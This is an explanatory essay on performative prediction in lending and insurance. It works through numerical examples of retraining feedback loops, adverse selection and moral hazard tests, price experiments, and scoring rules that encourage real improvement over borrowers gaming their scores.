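The number μ is how far each group's default rate would be from 50% if the lender treated everyone alike. The model's only setting, θ, is how far apart it places the groups, and ε is how strongly its predictions widen the actual gap in default rates, for example through interest rates. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3.

A lender that has treated everyone alike sees default rates of 60% in the risky group and 40% in the other, so it fits θ = 0.1. Using that model raises the risky group's rate to 63%. Each retraining sets the new θ to μ + ε × (old θ), so θ rises to 0.13, then 0.139, and converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. At that value, the model correctly predicts that 64.3% of the risky group will default.

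This stable model does not have the lowest error. The average squared error has two parts, the unpredictability of the outcomes and the square of the gap between predicted and actual rates:

PR(θ) = [¼ − (μ + εθ)²] + (μ + εθ − θ)².

It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25.

| θ | How the lender arrives at it | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Average squared error | Default rate overall if 80% of borrowers are risky |
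|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats everyone alike | 50% | 60% | 0.250 | 56.0% |
| 0.1 | Fits the old data | 60% | 63% | 0.234 | 57.8% |
| 0.143 | Retrains until stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 58.6% |
| 0.25 | Minimises performative risk | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 | 60.5% |

The optimal model overstates the risky group's default rate by 7.5 points, yet its average error is lower than the stable model's. Using it raises the risky group's default rate from 64.3% to 67.5% and lowers the safe group's from 35.7% to 32.5%. Outcomes become easier to predict because more people in each group do the same thing, and this more than offsets the error in the estimate.

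If the groups are the same size, the extra defaults in one cancel the avoided defaults in the other. But the average error is the same in both groups, so their sizes don't affect which model is optimal. When most borrowers are risky, as in the last column, total defaults rise as the error falls. The lender would then get the fewest defaults by treating everyone alike, which gives the largest error in the table.

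A low error after deployment therefore doesn't show that a lender has achieved its objective. Checking only whether predictions match outcomes would also miss the harm, because the stable model's predictions match perfectly even though it raises the risky group's default rate by more than four points. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction.

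The lowest-error model can be the worse choice even when a lender uses predictions to help people. Suppose the lender offers debt advice to borrowers it flags as risky, and the advice works, so ε = −0.3. The stable model now has θ = 0.077 and the optimal one θ = 0.0625. The risky group defaults at 57.7% under the stable model and 58.1% under the optimal one. The optimal model results in less help because help makes the groups more alike, and so harder to tell apart. The optimal weight is below the stable one, as in Frankel and Kartik's example of gaming.

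Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" to mean fitting the current data and "steering" to mean moving people towards data that are easier to predict. Retraining involves only learning. On data gathered under the stable model, the model with θ = 0.25 has an error of 0.241 and the stable model has an error of 0.230, so an analyst comparing the two would reject the model with θ = 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces never give the lender a reason to doubt it.

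How much this matters again depends on sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how much the error can change when one person's record changes. The two models are therefore nearly the same if people barely respond, but the guarantee weakens as ε grows. Fybish and Susnjak warn that in some settings retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

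A lender could steer people further by deceiving them. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that disclose one model and make decisions with another. Suppose the borrowers in the two-group example respond to the prediction the lender shows them. The lender could show them θ = 0.5, which predicts that everyone in the risky group is certain to default, and secretly use θ = 0.25. Three quarters of the risky group would then default, as the hidden model predicted, and the error would fall to 0.188.

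### Who has the power to steer

Steering requires influence over people, and some companies have much more of it than others. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a measure of this influence. Let *z*(*u*) be the data that person *u* produces now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) the data the same person would produce if the firm took action *f*, such as changing its scoring formula. Then

performative power = the maximum over *f* of the average over *u* of E[ dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*)) ],

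where "dist" is whatever measure of change the investigator cares about. It could be the change in a borrower's card balance, or in the chance of default.

A firm with little performative power can't do much better than fit its model to its current data. A monopoly can have a great deal of this power, because people will put up with almost anything short of giving up the service. Alternatives reduce the power, and in a simple model, two firms with interchangeable services are enough to bring it to zero. If Alder's high-balance customers could all borrow elsewhere at 10%, its rate of 13.5% would make them leave rather than push any of them into default.

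The same reasoning suggests that a widely shared score may have far more power than any lender that uses it. A borrower can avoid one bank's formula by going to another bank, but not if both buy their scores from the same company.

Measuring the effect of one of a firm's actions by experiment gives a lower bound on its performative power, which is defined as the largest effect that any of its possible actions could have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give Google as an example. Experiments found that moving a search result down the page could cut its clicks by up to 66%. From this and assumed traffic shares, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a rival shopping service. A comparable experiment in lending would randomly vary interest rates among similar borrowers and compare their default rates.

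### How a lender could learn the distribution map

To find the optimal model, or to predict the harm a new one might do, a lender has to know something about D(θ) for models it hasn't used yet. It can try several models and see how people respond. Each trial gives the lender a new set of data on which it can test any other model. If it also knows roughly how sensitive people are to changes in the model, it can rule out many models without trying them. But the trials affect borrowers. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

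Another approach is to assume a general form for the response, such as every borrower shifting each feature in proportion to its weight in the model, and estimate the missing numbers from a few trials. This takes much less data, but if the assumed form is wrong, collecting more data won't remove the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the approach can still beat methods without such assumptions when data are scarce.

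The task is easier when predictions affect outcomes but not features, as when an interest rate based on the prediction causes a default. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose training a second model that takes the original prediction as an extra input. A lender could then estimate how often a person with a given file would default after a prediction of 10%, and how often after one of 20%.

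Alder's records couldn't answer that question. Every high-balance customer pays 13.5% and every low-balance customer pays 6.8%, so nobody can separate the effect of the balance from the effect of the rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the separation is possible:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so that similar people receive different ones.
- The predictions come in steps. If the interest rate drops at a score of 730, borrowers at 729 and 731 have almost the same file but pay different rates, and a difference in their defaults is probably due to the rate.
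- The deployed model is more complicated than the true link between features and outcomes. Its quirks then give similar people different predictions, much as randomness would.

All three require the lender to have recorded its predictions when it made them. Randomness also raises an ethical problem. Fybish and Susnjak discuss hold-out sets, groups that an institution deliberately treats without using the model, and point out that patients in these groups may miss care they need. A lender that randomised its rates would overcharge some borrowers in order to measure the harm overcharging causes.

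### Can a real lender use the theory?

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population changed under a range of different models. Such a dataset would be expensive to collect and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried. Most researchers instead take real records and simulate people's responses using an assumed rule. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), for example, uses data from the same credit competition as Perdomo and colleagues. It tests prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ranges based on old data fell well short of 90% as simulated manipulation increased, while a method that accounts for the response when retraining stayed close to the target by using wider ranges. Like the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, this test shows what would happen if borrowers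 followed the assumed rule, but it gives no evidence that they do.

The closest thing to a test on real data comes from cases in which predictions change only outcomes. Researchers have applied the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues to a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. The predictions can't change the features the system uses, such as past marks, which removes much of the difficulty present in credit scoring, where predictions can change the features too.

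Time is another obstacle. The theory assumes that people finish responding before the lender retrains, but borrowers may take years to learn what improves their scores under a new model. Defaults are also slow to appear. Bureau scores usually predict outcomes over 24 months, so three rounds of retraining would take about six years, and the economy would change in the meantime. Some researchers have extended the theory to populations where only a fraction of people respond in each period, and proved that retraining can still converge. Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no way to avoid the wait when a lender has to learn from real borrowers.

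Lenders also see repayment only from the people they approve. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can badly mislead retraining, even when nobody responds to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a feature value of −1 and 10% have +1. The model has a single weight on that feature, and the lender approves anyone whose score is zero or more. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and it would approve everybody. With any positive weight, the lender approves only the 10%, sees that all of them repay, and raises the weight as far as it can, so it never learns that the other 90% would repay too. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range of possible repayment chances for each refused applicant and fit the model to the worst case in that range. In a simulated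 lending market, this gave results close to those from retraining with everyone's outcomes.

The mathematical conditions are also demanding. Large neural networks generally don't have an error curve shaped like a single steep-sided bowl, and few borrowers could respond to a model's exact weights, which they never see. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work that avoids both problems by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions instead of its weights. Convergence then requires the error to curve upwards as the predictions change, which is much easier for a neural network to meet. However, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite results showing that when people respond in simple, realistic ways, retraining on limited data can settle far from the optimal model or fail to settle.

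Leaving out people's reasons can also make it harder to choose a remedy. A distribution map that recorded only how often Alder's high scorers defaulted would be the same whether adverse selection or Alder's prices caused the defaults, and a model retrained on that group would make the same predictions. Lower rates for high-balance customers would help only if the rates were causing the defaults. If the newcomers had come because they expected financial trouble, Alder would have to change what it offers or learn more about who is applying.

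## Third view: watch who applies and what cover they buy

Economists who study insurance worry more about who applies than about what people write on the application. A driver can answer every question truthfully and still know something the insurer doesn't, such as that her new job means driving home late at night. If people who know they are at higher risk buy more cover than others, claims rise even though nobody has gamed anything. Economists can look for this pattern in insurers' data, which record every claim and what it cost.

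Insured people might claim more because higher-risk people buy more cover (adverse selection) or because having cover changes what people do (moral hazard). A driver with full cover may stop paying to park in a garage, or may choose a more expensive repair shop after an accident. A better score can reduce adverse selection, but it does little to stop people taking less care once they are insured.

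### How a single price drives out good risks

Akerlof explained adverse selection with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the cars left on sale are worse than average.

He thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the price rises, the people still willing to pay are increasingly those who are sure they will need treatment. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The survey also showed that insured men over 65 spent less on medical care than uninsured men of that age, which suggests that insurers were turning sick people away as well.

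Suppose an insurer has 400 possible customers in four equal groups, with expected claims of $200, $400, $600 and $800 a year. Each person would pay up to $150 more than their own expected claims to be insured. Customers know which group they are in, but the insurer does not. The insurer has no costs besides claims, and competition keeps its price down to the average claim.

It starts at $500, the average for all four groups. The $200 group would pay at most $350, so it doesn't buy.

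| Price | Groups that buy | Average claims of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $400, $600, $800 | $600 |
| $600 | $600, $800 | $700 |
| $700 | $600, $800 | $700 |

The price settles at $700, and half the market, 200 people, goes without cover. Cover would have been worth $150 more to each of them than it cost to provide, so the total loss is $30,000 a year.

Each change of price here is a round of retraining, and $700 is stable in the sense used in performative prediction. The insurer can't see a problem in its claims records, because people who don't buy file no claims. A price of $800 would also be stable, because only the $800 group would buy and its claims would match the price exactly. Retraining would never lower that price, although a rival could charge $710, attract both of the riskier groups and make a profit.

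### Better information and false information

With a score that separated all four groups, the insurer could charge each group its own expected claims, and all 400 people would buy, but the $800 group would pay $800 instead of $700. With a cruder score that only separated the two lower groups from the two higher ones, the prices would be $300 and $700. Everyone would still buy, and nobody would face a higher price than before.

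But extra information can also shrink a market. Suppose three equal groups have expected claims of $400, $500 and $720, and each is again willing to pay $150 more than its expected claims. At a single price of $540, everyone buys. If the insurer then gets a score that identifies only the $500 group, the price for the other two groups has to cover their average expected claims of $560. The $400 group would pay only $550, so it leaves, and a third of the customers are uninsured even though the score made no mistakes.

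False information does harm in the same way. Suppose that, under the earlier crude score with prices of $300 and $700, a quarter of the people in the $600 and $800 groups can falsify their features to get the lower price. Average claims at that price rise to $380, so the $200 group leaves, which raises the price to $500. The 50 people who cheated save $10,000 between them. The honest people in the lower two groups lose $25,000, mostly because each person in the $400 group now pays $200 more. Akerlof made this point about dishonest sellers, who harm society by driving away honest trade as well as by taking money from buyers.

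The damage depends on how many people cheat. If no more than one in seven of the higher risks falsify their features, the $200 group stays. If more than half do, the $400 group leaves as well, and everyone still insured pays $700, as they would with no score. Models of strategic classification usually assume a fixed pool of applicants, so they would include the bad risks who got in but miss the good risks who left.

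### What people reveal when they choose their cover

An insurer without a good score can still learn about its customers by offering them a choice of contracts. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out how. In their model a person has income *W* and loses *d* in an accident, which happens with probability *p*. A contract costs α₁ if there is no accident and pays α₂, after deducting the premium, if there is one. The person chooses the contract with the highest expected utility,

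(1 − *p*)*U*(*W* − α₁) + *pU*(*W* − *d* + α₂),

where *U* measures how much the person values a given income. The insurer's expected profit is (1 − *p*)α₁ − *p*α₂. Someone with a higher *p* is more likely to collect the payout, and so will give up more money for an extra dollar of cover. The insurer can use this difference to sort its customers.

In the four-group example, the $600 and $800 groups both paid $700 for full cover. Suppose a rival offers to cover 90% of losses for $610, and that people value 90% cover at 90% of what they would pay for full cover. The $600 group values the new contract at $675 and gains $65 from it, compared with $50 from the old one, so it switches. The $800 group would gain $245 instead of $250, so it stays. The rival makes $70 on each customer, while the first insurer keeps only the customers who pay $700 and claim $800. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that a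 rival can always break up a shared contract in this way.

In their model, the only contracts that can last are ones that separate people by risk. The worst risks get full cover at their own price, and everyone else gets cheaper cover, but so little of it that no worse risk wants to switch. A menu like this for all four groups would be:

| Share of losses covered | Price | Group that chooses it | Gain to each buyer |
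|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $800 | $800 | $150 |
| 40% | $240 | $600 | $60 |
| 17% | $68 | $400 | $25.50 |
| 7% | $14 | $200 | $10.50 |

The insurer now knows everyone's group without a score, but the lowest risks have almost no insurance. Each of them would gain $150 from full cover at their own price. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that the high risks gain nothing from the low risks' lack of cover, since they get full cover at their own price whether or not the low risks exist. If the high risks admitted their risk, everyone else could have full cover too. A score that nobody could falsify would have the same effect.

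Sometimes no set of contracts lasts. Suppose only the $600 and $800 groups exist, and the $800 group is a fifth the size of the other. A single price of about $633 for full cover would leave both groups better off than the menu does, so an insurer offering it would win all the customers. But a rival could win the $600 group with 90% cover for $550. The market would keep switching between the two.

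This result depends on each customer buying from only one insurer, an assumption that Rothschild and Stiglitz themselves call objectionable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let insurers and customers choose what to disclose about their contracts. They found that an equilibrium always exists. In it, everyone buys the same contract, and high-risk customers also buy undisclosed extra cover elsewhere at a higher price.

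### Do people with more cover claim more?

These theories predict that, among people whom the insurer treats as identical, those with more cover will have more claims. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié turned this into a test in 2000. Let *y* be 1 if a driver buys comprehensive cover and 0 if not, let *z* be 1 if the driver makes a claim, and let *x* be all the features the insurer can see. The test measures the correlation

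ρ(*x*) = cov(*y*, *z* | *x*) / √[var(*y* | *x*) × var(*z* | *x*)].

The correlation between cover and risk must be measured after accounting for *x*. If young drivers buy more cover and crash more, but the insurer already charges them for the extra risk, the pattern is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Any correlation that remains would mean that cover is related to risk in some way the features miss.

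Maliar and Salanié (2022), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks*, reran the test on 6,330 French drivers from a 1989 survey who had held a licence for a year or less. Third-party insurance is compulsory in France, and comprehensive policies also pay for damage to the driver's own car. The researchers counted only claims for accidents that were the driver's fault, because the difference between the two kinds of cover matters only in those accidents. About 7.5% of drivers with third-party cover had such a claim, compared with 5.7% of those with comprehensive cover. After accounting for features such as the age of the car, and for policies that lasted only part of the year, the correlation between cover and claims was −0.007, with a standard error of 0.025. Any true correlation in this group is therefore probably close to zero.

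Other results for car insurance are mixed. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, found a positive correlation in a French dataset. *Testing for Asymmetric Information and Learning* reports one in South Korea too, though the difference in claims was economically small. The correlation was stronger among new policyholders and inexperienced drivers, as one would expect if insurers gradually learn what their customers know. Robinson, Sloan and Eldred (2018), in *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk*, list two more studies that found no correlation, an Israeli one that found a positive correlation, and a German one that found correlations that were either zero or small. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, reviewed the whole literature and concluded that results vary between markets,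 and even between groups of policies within a market.

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

A positive correlation doesn't show which problem an insurer has. In the four-group example at $700, insured people lose $700 on average and uninsured people lose $300. The records would look the same if there were 400 identical people, half of whom happened to buy cover, and each lost $300 a year when uninsured but took so little care when insured that they lost $700. The insurer needs better features in the four-group case. No feature would help when the people are identical, so the insurer should leave them to bear part of each loss, which gives them a reason to be careful.

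A correlation of zero is ambiguous too, because cautious people may both buy more insurance and have fewer accidents. Economists call this advantageous selection. Robinson and colleagues studied it by surveying people in four US states who both drove and drank alcohol. They asked about attitudes to risk, reckless driving and expected accidents, and interviewed them again about a year later. The correlation between cover and accidents was zero only because two effects cancelled out: safer drivers bought more liability cover, but having more cover made people riskier.

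In an earlier working paper, *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?*, the same three researchers, Sloan, Robinson and Eldred, reported a positive correlation and attributed almost all of it to adverse selection. The two papers' conclusions are very different, which is a reason not to put much weight on either attempt to separate the two effects from survey answers.

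Advantageous selection is better known from other markets. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found in 2006 that low-risk people were more cautious and preferred more generous long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar help. Also according to the blog, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found the opposite in 2007. In their study, riskier people were more averse to risk, which would make adverse selection worse.

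When cautious people buy the most cover, a market can end up with too much insurance instead of too little. Suppose half the customers are cautious, expect claims of $400 and would pay $700 for cover. The other half enjoy taking risks, expect claims of $600 and would pay only $550. At the average price of $500 everyone buys, although covering each risk-taker costs the insurer $50 more than the cover is worth to that customer.

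Researchers can also miss a link between risk and cover if they measure cover only by its amount. An annuity pays an income for life, so the bad risks for the insurer are buyers who live a long time. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2000) examines every annuity that one large British insurer had sold since the early 1980s. Death rates did not differ between buyers of large and small annuities, but they did differ according to whether payments rose over time and whether the buyer's estate would receive money after an early death. Someone who expects to live to 95 has good reason to want rising payments, and someone in poor health has good reason to want money to go to their estate.

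Adverse selection may be strongest in markets where so few people can buy a policy that researchers have few claims to study. BSI Economics' *Gaining a better understanding of insurance markets through information asymmetries* concludes that hidden information has minor effects in car insurance but causes serious problems in long-term care, and can by itself explain why private unemployment insurance barely exists.

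### Change the price and see who stays

In *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen developed a test for selection that moral hazard does not affect. They compare groups of similar people who were offered the same policy at different prices, and look only at those who bought it. These buyers all have the same cover, so differences in cover can't explain differences in their claims. If average claims are higher among buyers at the higher price, the people deterred by that price were better risks, which is adverse selection. If average claims are lower, selection is advantageous.

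In the four-group example, buyers would have average claims of $500 at a price of $300, $600 at $500 and $700 at $600. These points trace out an average cost curve, *AC*(*p*). With the number of buyers at each price, *D*(*p*), one can also work out the marginal cost, which is the expected claims of the people who are just willing to pay *p*:

*MC*(*p*) = d[*AC*(*p*) × *D*(*p*)] / d*D*(*p*).

Insuring someone is worthwhile if they would pay more than this marginal cost. But a competitive insurer has to charge the average cost, which is higher under adverse selection, so some people worth insuring go without.

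The researchers applied the test to Alcoa, an aluminium company that introduced new health plans for its US staff in 2004. The heads of about forty business units chose from a set of price lists, so people doing similar jobs could face different prices for the same two plans. The main difference was that one plan made families pay the first $500 of their medical costs each year. Among 3,779 salaried employees with family cover, the better plan cost between $384 and $659 more.

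Each $100 added to that price reduced the share of employees choosing the better plan by seven percentage points. Each extra dollar raised the average cost of insuring those who still chose it by about 16 cents. This is adverse selection, and it would push the competitive price up to $463, compared with an efficient price of $264. Yet the estimated loss was only $9.55 per employee per year, because most of the people priced out did not value the better plan much above what it cost to provide. A subsidy large enough to remove the loss would cost society about $45 per employee.

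Einav and colleagues warn that these figures apply only to Alcoa. Nobody there paid less than $384, so the efficient price is extrapolated from the data. Their method also treats the plans as fixed, so it misses the kind of harm in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, where low-risk people can get only a small amount of cover.

They also estimated that if insurers set separate prices for families of three, four, and five or more, the loss from adverse selection would rise from $9.55 to $12.92 per employee. As in the three-group example, adding another accurate feature to a score could make the market work less well.

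The same approach can also measure moral hazard. A researcher estimates one marginal cost curve from people who chose the better plan and another from those who chose the basic one. Both curves measure the extra cost of the better plan, so for people willing to pay the same amount for it, the gap between the curves shows how much the cover itself changed spending. At Alcoa, the researchers could not rule out that the gap was zero.

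### Surprise interest rates

Alder, the lender in the first example, could not tell whether risky newcomers or its own prices had caused its high scorers' defaults. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2016) describes an experiment that separates these two causes. In 2003, a South African lender that specialised in high-risk borrowers mailed loan offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered an interest rate chosen at random, within limits that depended on the client's risk category. 5,028 clients applied, and the lender approved 4,348 of them.

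After approval, 41% of borrowers learned that they would pay a lower rate than the one in their letter. Once the paperwork was complete, the lender also told a random 47% that they would get the same low rate on any loan in the next year if they repaid this one on time. Neither the borrowers nor the loan officers knew about these offers in advance. With three separate random choices, the researchers could make three comparisons:

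- **Who applies.** Some borrowers responded to a high rate and others to a low one, but both ended up paying the same low rate. If those who responded to the high rate default more, high rates attract worse risks.
- **What the rate does.** Some borrowers responded to the same high rate, but only part of them received the surprise reduction. They are the same kind of applicant, so a difference in defaults comes from the rate they actually pay.
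- **What an incentive does.** Some borrowers have identical loans, but only part of them will lose a cheap future loan if they default. Their current repayments are the same, so a difference in defaults comes from how hard they try to repay.

Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence that high rates attracted riskier borrowers. By their rough estimate, moral hazard caused 13% to 21% of defaults. The selection result may not apply to new customers, because the borrowers in the study had all repaid the lender before, so the lender already knew much of what a new customer could hide.

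Some of the defaults in a lender's training data therefore depend on the terms it offered, as researchers in performative prediction assume.

### Testing prices set by machine learning

None of these results shows how much selection remains once an insurer sets prices with a large learned model. The French policies date from 1989, and people, not algorithms, set the prices at Alcoa. A model with more features should leave customers with less private knowledge, but they may know the very things it misses. Competitors' models may also pick out different good risks.

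To run the correlation test on such an insurer, a researcher would need a model at least as detailed as the insurer's own. Otherwise they might find a link between cover and claims that the insurer already charges for. Even the nine features in the French data can be combined in more than 2.5 million ways, so Maliar and Salanié used a neural network. It predicted people's choice of cover well, but did no better than older methods at predicting claims. They also let the correlation differ from driver to driver. Most estimates fell between −0.2 and 0.2, with standard errors of about 0.1, so the sample was too small to show which kinds of drivers, if any, had useful private knowledge. An insurer with millions of policies would have a much better chance of finding out.

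Richer data on behaviour could also help separate moral hazard from selection. In *Unraveling the Causal Mechanisms behind Moral Hazard in China's Auto Industry*, Jin, Peng and colleagues used factory-installed devices to follow 981 Chinese policyholders in 2017, before and after they bought insurance. The insurer had no part in collecting the data, so the drivers had no score to improve. The researchers found no moral hazard, and people who bought more than the compulsory cover drove less riskily afterwards than those who didn't. They suggest that the extra cover may have made people more careful. But drivers chose their own cover, and the result would look much the same if those who were becoming more careful anyway had bought more.

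An insurer could get firmer evidence by adapting the Alcoa test. The insurer would vary the price slightly at random among people with the same score, then compare the claims of those who bought at each price. If average claims rise with the price, customers are acting on something the score leaves out. Regulators often limit how insurers set prices, so an insurer may not be free to run this test, and it would also need enough claims to detect a small difference. But the insurer does not need to know what its customers are hiding, or to have any claims from the people who left.

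## Fourth view: score what causes good outcomes

Researchers in causal scoring think lenders and insurers can sometimes benefit when people respond to their scores. If the easiest way to raise a score is to become a better risk, people who want a higher score will also default or crash less. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of car insurers that charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. If the course teaches people to drive safely, the discount prevents accidents and the score stays accurate however many people respond, so the insurer would benefit from publishing its formula. But if the course only attracts drivers who are already careful, it will stop identifying them once everyone takes it to get the discount.

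### Effort that games and effort that improves

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. The designer sees only the features that result. Feature *i* has the value

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + …),

where *x*₁ is the effort spent on the first activity, α₁ᵢ is how much each unit of that effort adds to feature *i*, and the function *f*ᵢ allows for diminishing returns. The person divides the effort in whatever way gives the highest score.

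Suppose Alder, the imaginary lender that scores people on card balances, starts looking at bank balances too. An hour spent moving card debt to a lender that doesn't report it improves the card-balance feature by three points, and an hour spent borrowing from a relative just before applying improves the bank-balance feature by three points. Neither affects the other feature. An hour spent cutting spending improves both, but only by two points each. The table shows how much one hour of each activity adds to the score.

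| Weight on card balance and bank balance | Hiding card debt | Padding the bank account | Spending less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 80% and 20% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Gaming is the quickest way to improve either feature alone, yet people will spend less as long as neither weight is above two thirds.

Balancing the weights doesn't always work. If an hour of gaming added five points, a borrower could replace an hour of spending less with 24 minutes of each kind of gaming, reach the same values for both features, and save 12 minutes. No rule could then make spending less worthwhile unless it sometimes lowered people's scores for having better features. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. Where it is impossible, some weighted sum will encourage the activity the designer wants, and a computer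 can find the weights quickly. A weighted sum can encourage anything that a more complicated formula can.

The proof assumes that the designer knows how each activity affects each feature. It also covers one person at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that one set of weights will suit borrowers with different options. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully know the rule.

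When there is only one feature, people raise it in whichever way is easiest. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of tests can still favour honest effort, because real improvement partly lasts while gaming has to start again each time. Say a borrower needs ten extra points every year. Gaming costs $10 a point, or $100 a year. Improving costs $20 a point, but 80% of the gain carries over, so the borrower pays $200 in the first year and $40 a year after that. By the end of the third year, improving has cost $280 in total and gaming $300, though a borrower who thinks only about the current year would still game. Huang and colleagues design a series of gradually harder tests with growing rewards, on which someone who never games does better in the long run than someone who never improves.

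### Why past data can't show which changes help

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule *f* produces as

*I*(*f*) = E[outcome after people respond to *f*] − E[outcome before].

A scoring rule encourages improvement if *I*, the change in the share of customers who repay, is positive. Otherwise it encourages gaming. When 200 of Alder's customers paid down their cards, the share who repaid rose from 90% to 92%, so *I* was two percentage points. When 200 hid their debts instead, *I* was zero.

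They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules with a positive *I* must also be able to work out what causes what. A program that designs such rules would take past data and a list of how hard each change would be for people, then return a rule that leads to improvement or report that none exists. Card balances and missed payments go together, perhaps because large balances are hard to keep up with or because missed payments add fees to the balance. To find out which, a researcher could set missed payments as the outcome and specify that people can change only their balances. If balances affect missed payments, some change in balances will help, so the program must return a rule. If the effect runs only the other way, it must report that no such rule exists. Repeating this test for each linked pair of variables would give the direction of every link.

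Past data alone generally can't reveal this, because both explanations can produce the same records, so no such program can work without other information. The proof assumes that wherever one thing causes another, some change in the first would improve the second on average. This holds for a wide range of causal models but not all of them.

A score can include non-causal features and still encourage improvement. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature leads to improvement because changing the cause as well is easier than faking the feature alone. A no-claims discount could work like this. Past claims don't cause future accidents, but driving carefully may be the easiest way to keep a clean record. It may also be easier to pay for a small repair and not report it, so the insurer has to know how much money and effort each option takes for its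 customers.

### Learning causes from people's responses

A company can get the missing information by changing its rule and watching what happens. Suppose Cedar, an imaginary car insurer, finds that every customer who took a safety course also belongs to a motoring club, and that these customers cost $100 a year less in claims. Its records can't show whether the course or the club matters, so it gives $50 off for each. The course costs $60 and the club costs $10, so new customers join the club and skip the course. Their claims don't fall. Cedar then refits its model and moves the whole $100 discount to the course, and people start taking it.

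Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, prove that retraining can recover the true effect of every feature that enough people change. Retraining gives no information about features that people leave alone. In one of their examples, the second of two features matters twice as much as the first, but the initial model gives more weight to the first. Everyone changes the first, so the refitted model gives the second no weight, and nobody ever changes it. They propose putting a large weight on untested features until people respond by changing them, which a bank would find hard to defend.

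Cedar may also be overestimating how much the course reduces claims, since careful people may be more likely to take it. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) corrects for hidden differences like this by using changes in the rule. If Cedar offers a larger discount to a random half of its customers, the two halves should be equally careful to begin with. Suppose 40% of the customers offered the larger discount take the course, compared with 20% of the others, and their average claims are $10 lower. The 20 extra courses per 100 customers saved $1,000, or $50 each. The other $50 of the original gap came from differences between the people who took the course and those who didn't.

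Harris and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data based on 1,000 real student records. They set the effect of an admissions test on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression gave an estimate of about 0.05 grade points for every 100 extra test points. Their method converged on the correct value of zero, but the simulated students knew the rule exactly and responded as the theory assumes.

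The method requires the rule to affect outcomes only through the features. I doubt that most lenders could meet this condition, because a score that sets interest rates also affects defaults through those rates. To avoid this problem, a lender could adapt the South African experiment with surprise interest rates by announcing different scoring rules to different groups, then charging everyone the same rate.

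An insurer that only wants fewer accidents doesn't need to identify the causes. Shavit and colleagues propose announcing a different rule to each of several groups, with each rule rewarding one feature, and measuring how much each group's average outcome improves. The best weights are proportional to those improvements. If rewarding the course cuts average claims by $6 and an equal reward for driving less at night cuts them by $8, the weights should be in the ratio 3 to 4. This works even if the rewards change habits that the insurer can't see.

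The weights that prevent the most accidents may not be the ones that predict accidents best. Shavit and colleagues imagine an insurer that can't observe how defensively people drive:

- Minivan owners drive more defensively, perhaps because many are parents, so owning a minivan is a useful predictor. Buying one for the discount makes nobody safer.
- Owning a car doesn't itself reduce accidents, but people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, so rewarding ownership improves outcomes.
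- Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people how motorcyclists behave, which makes them safer. It also makes them more reckless, and the second effect is larger, so rewarding a true cause leads to more accidents.

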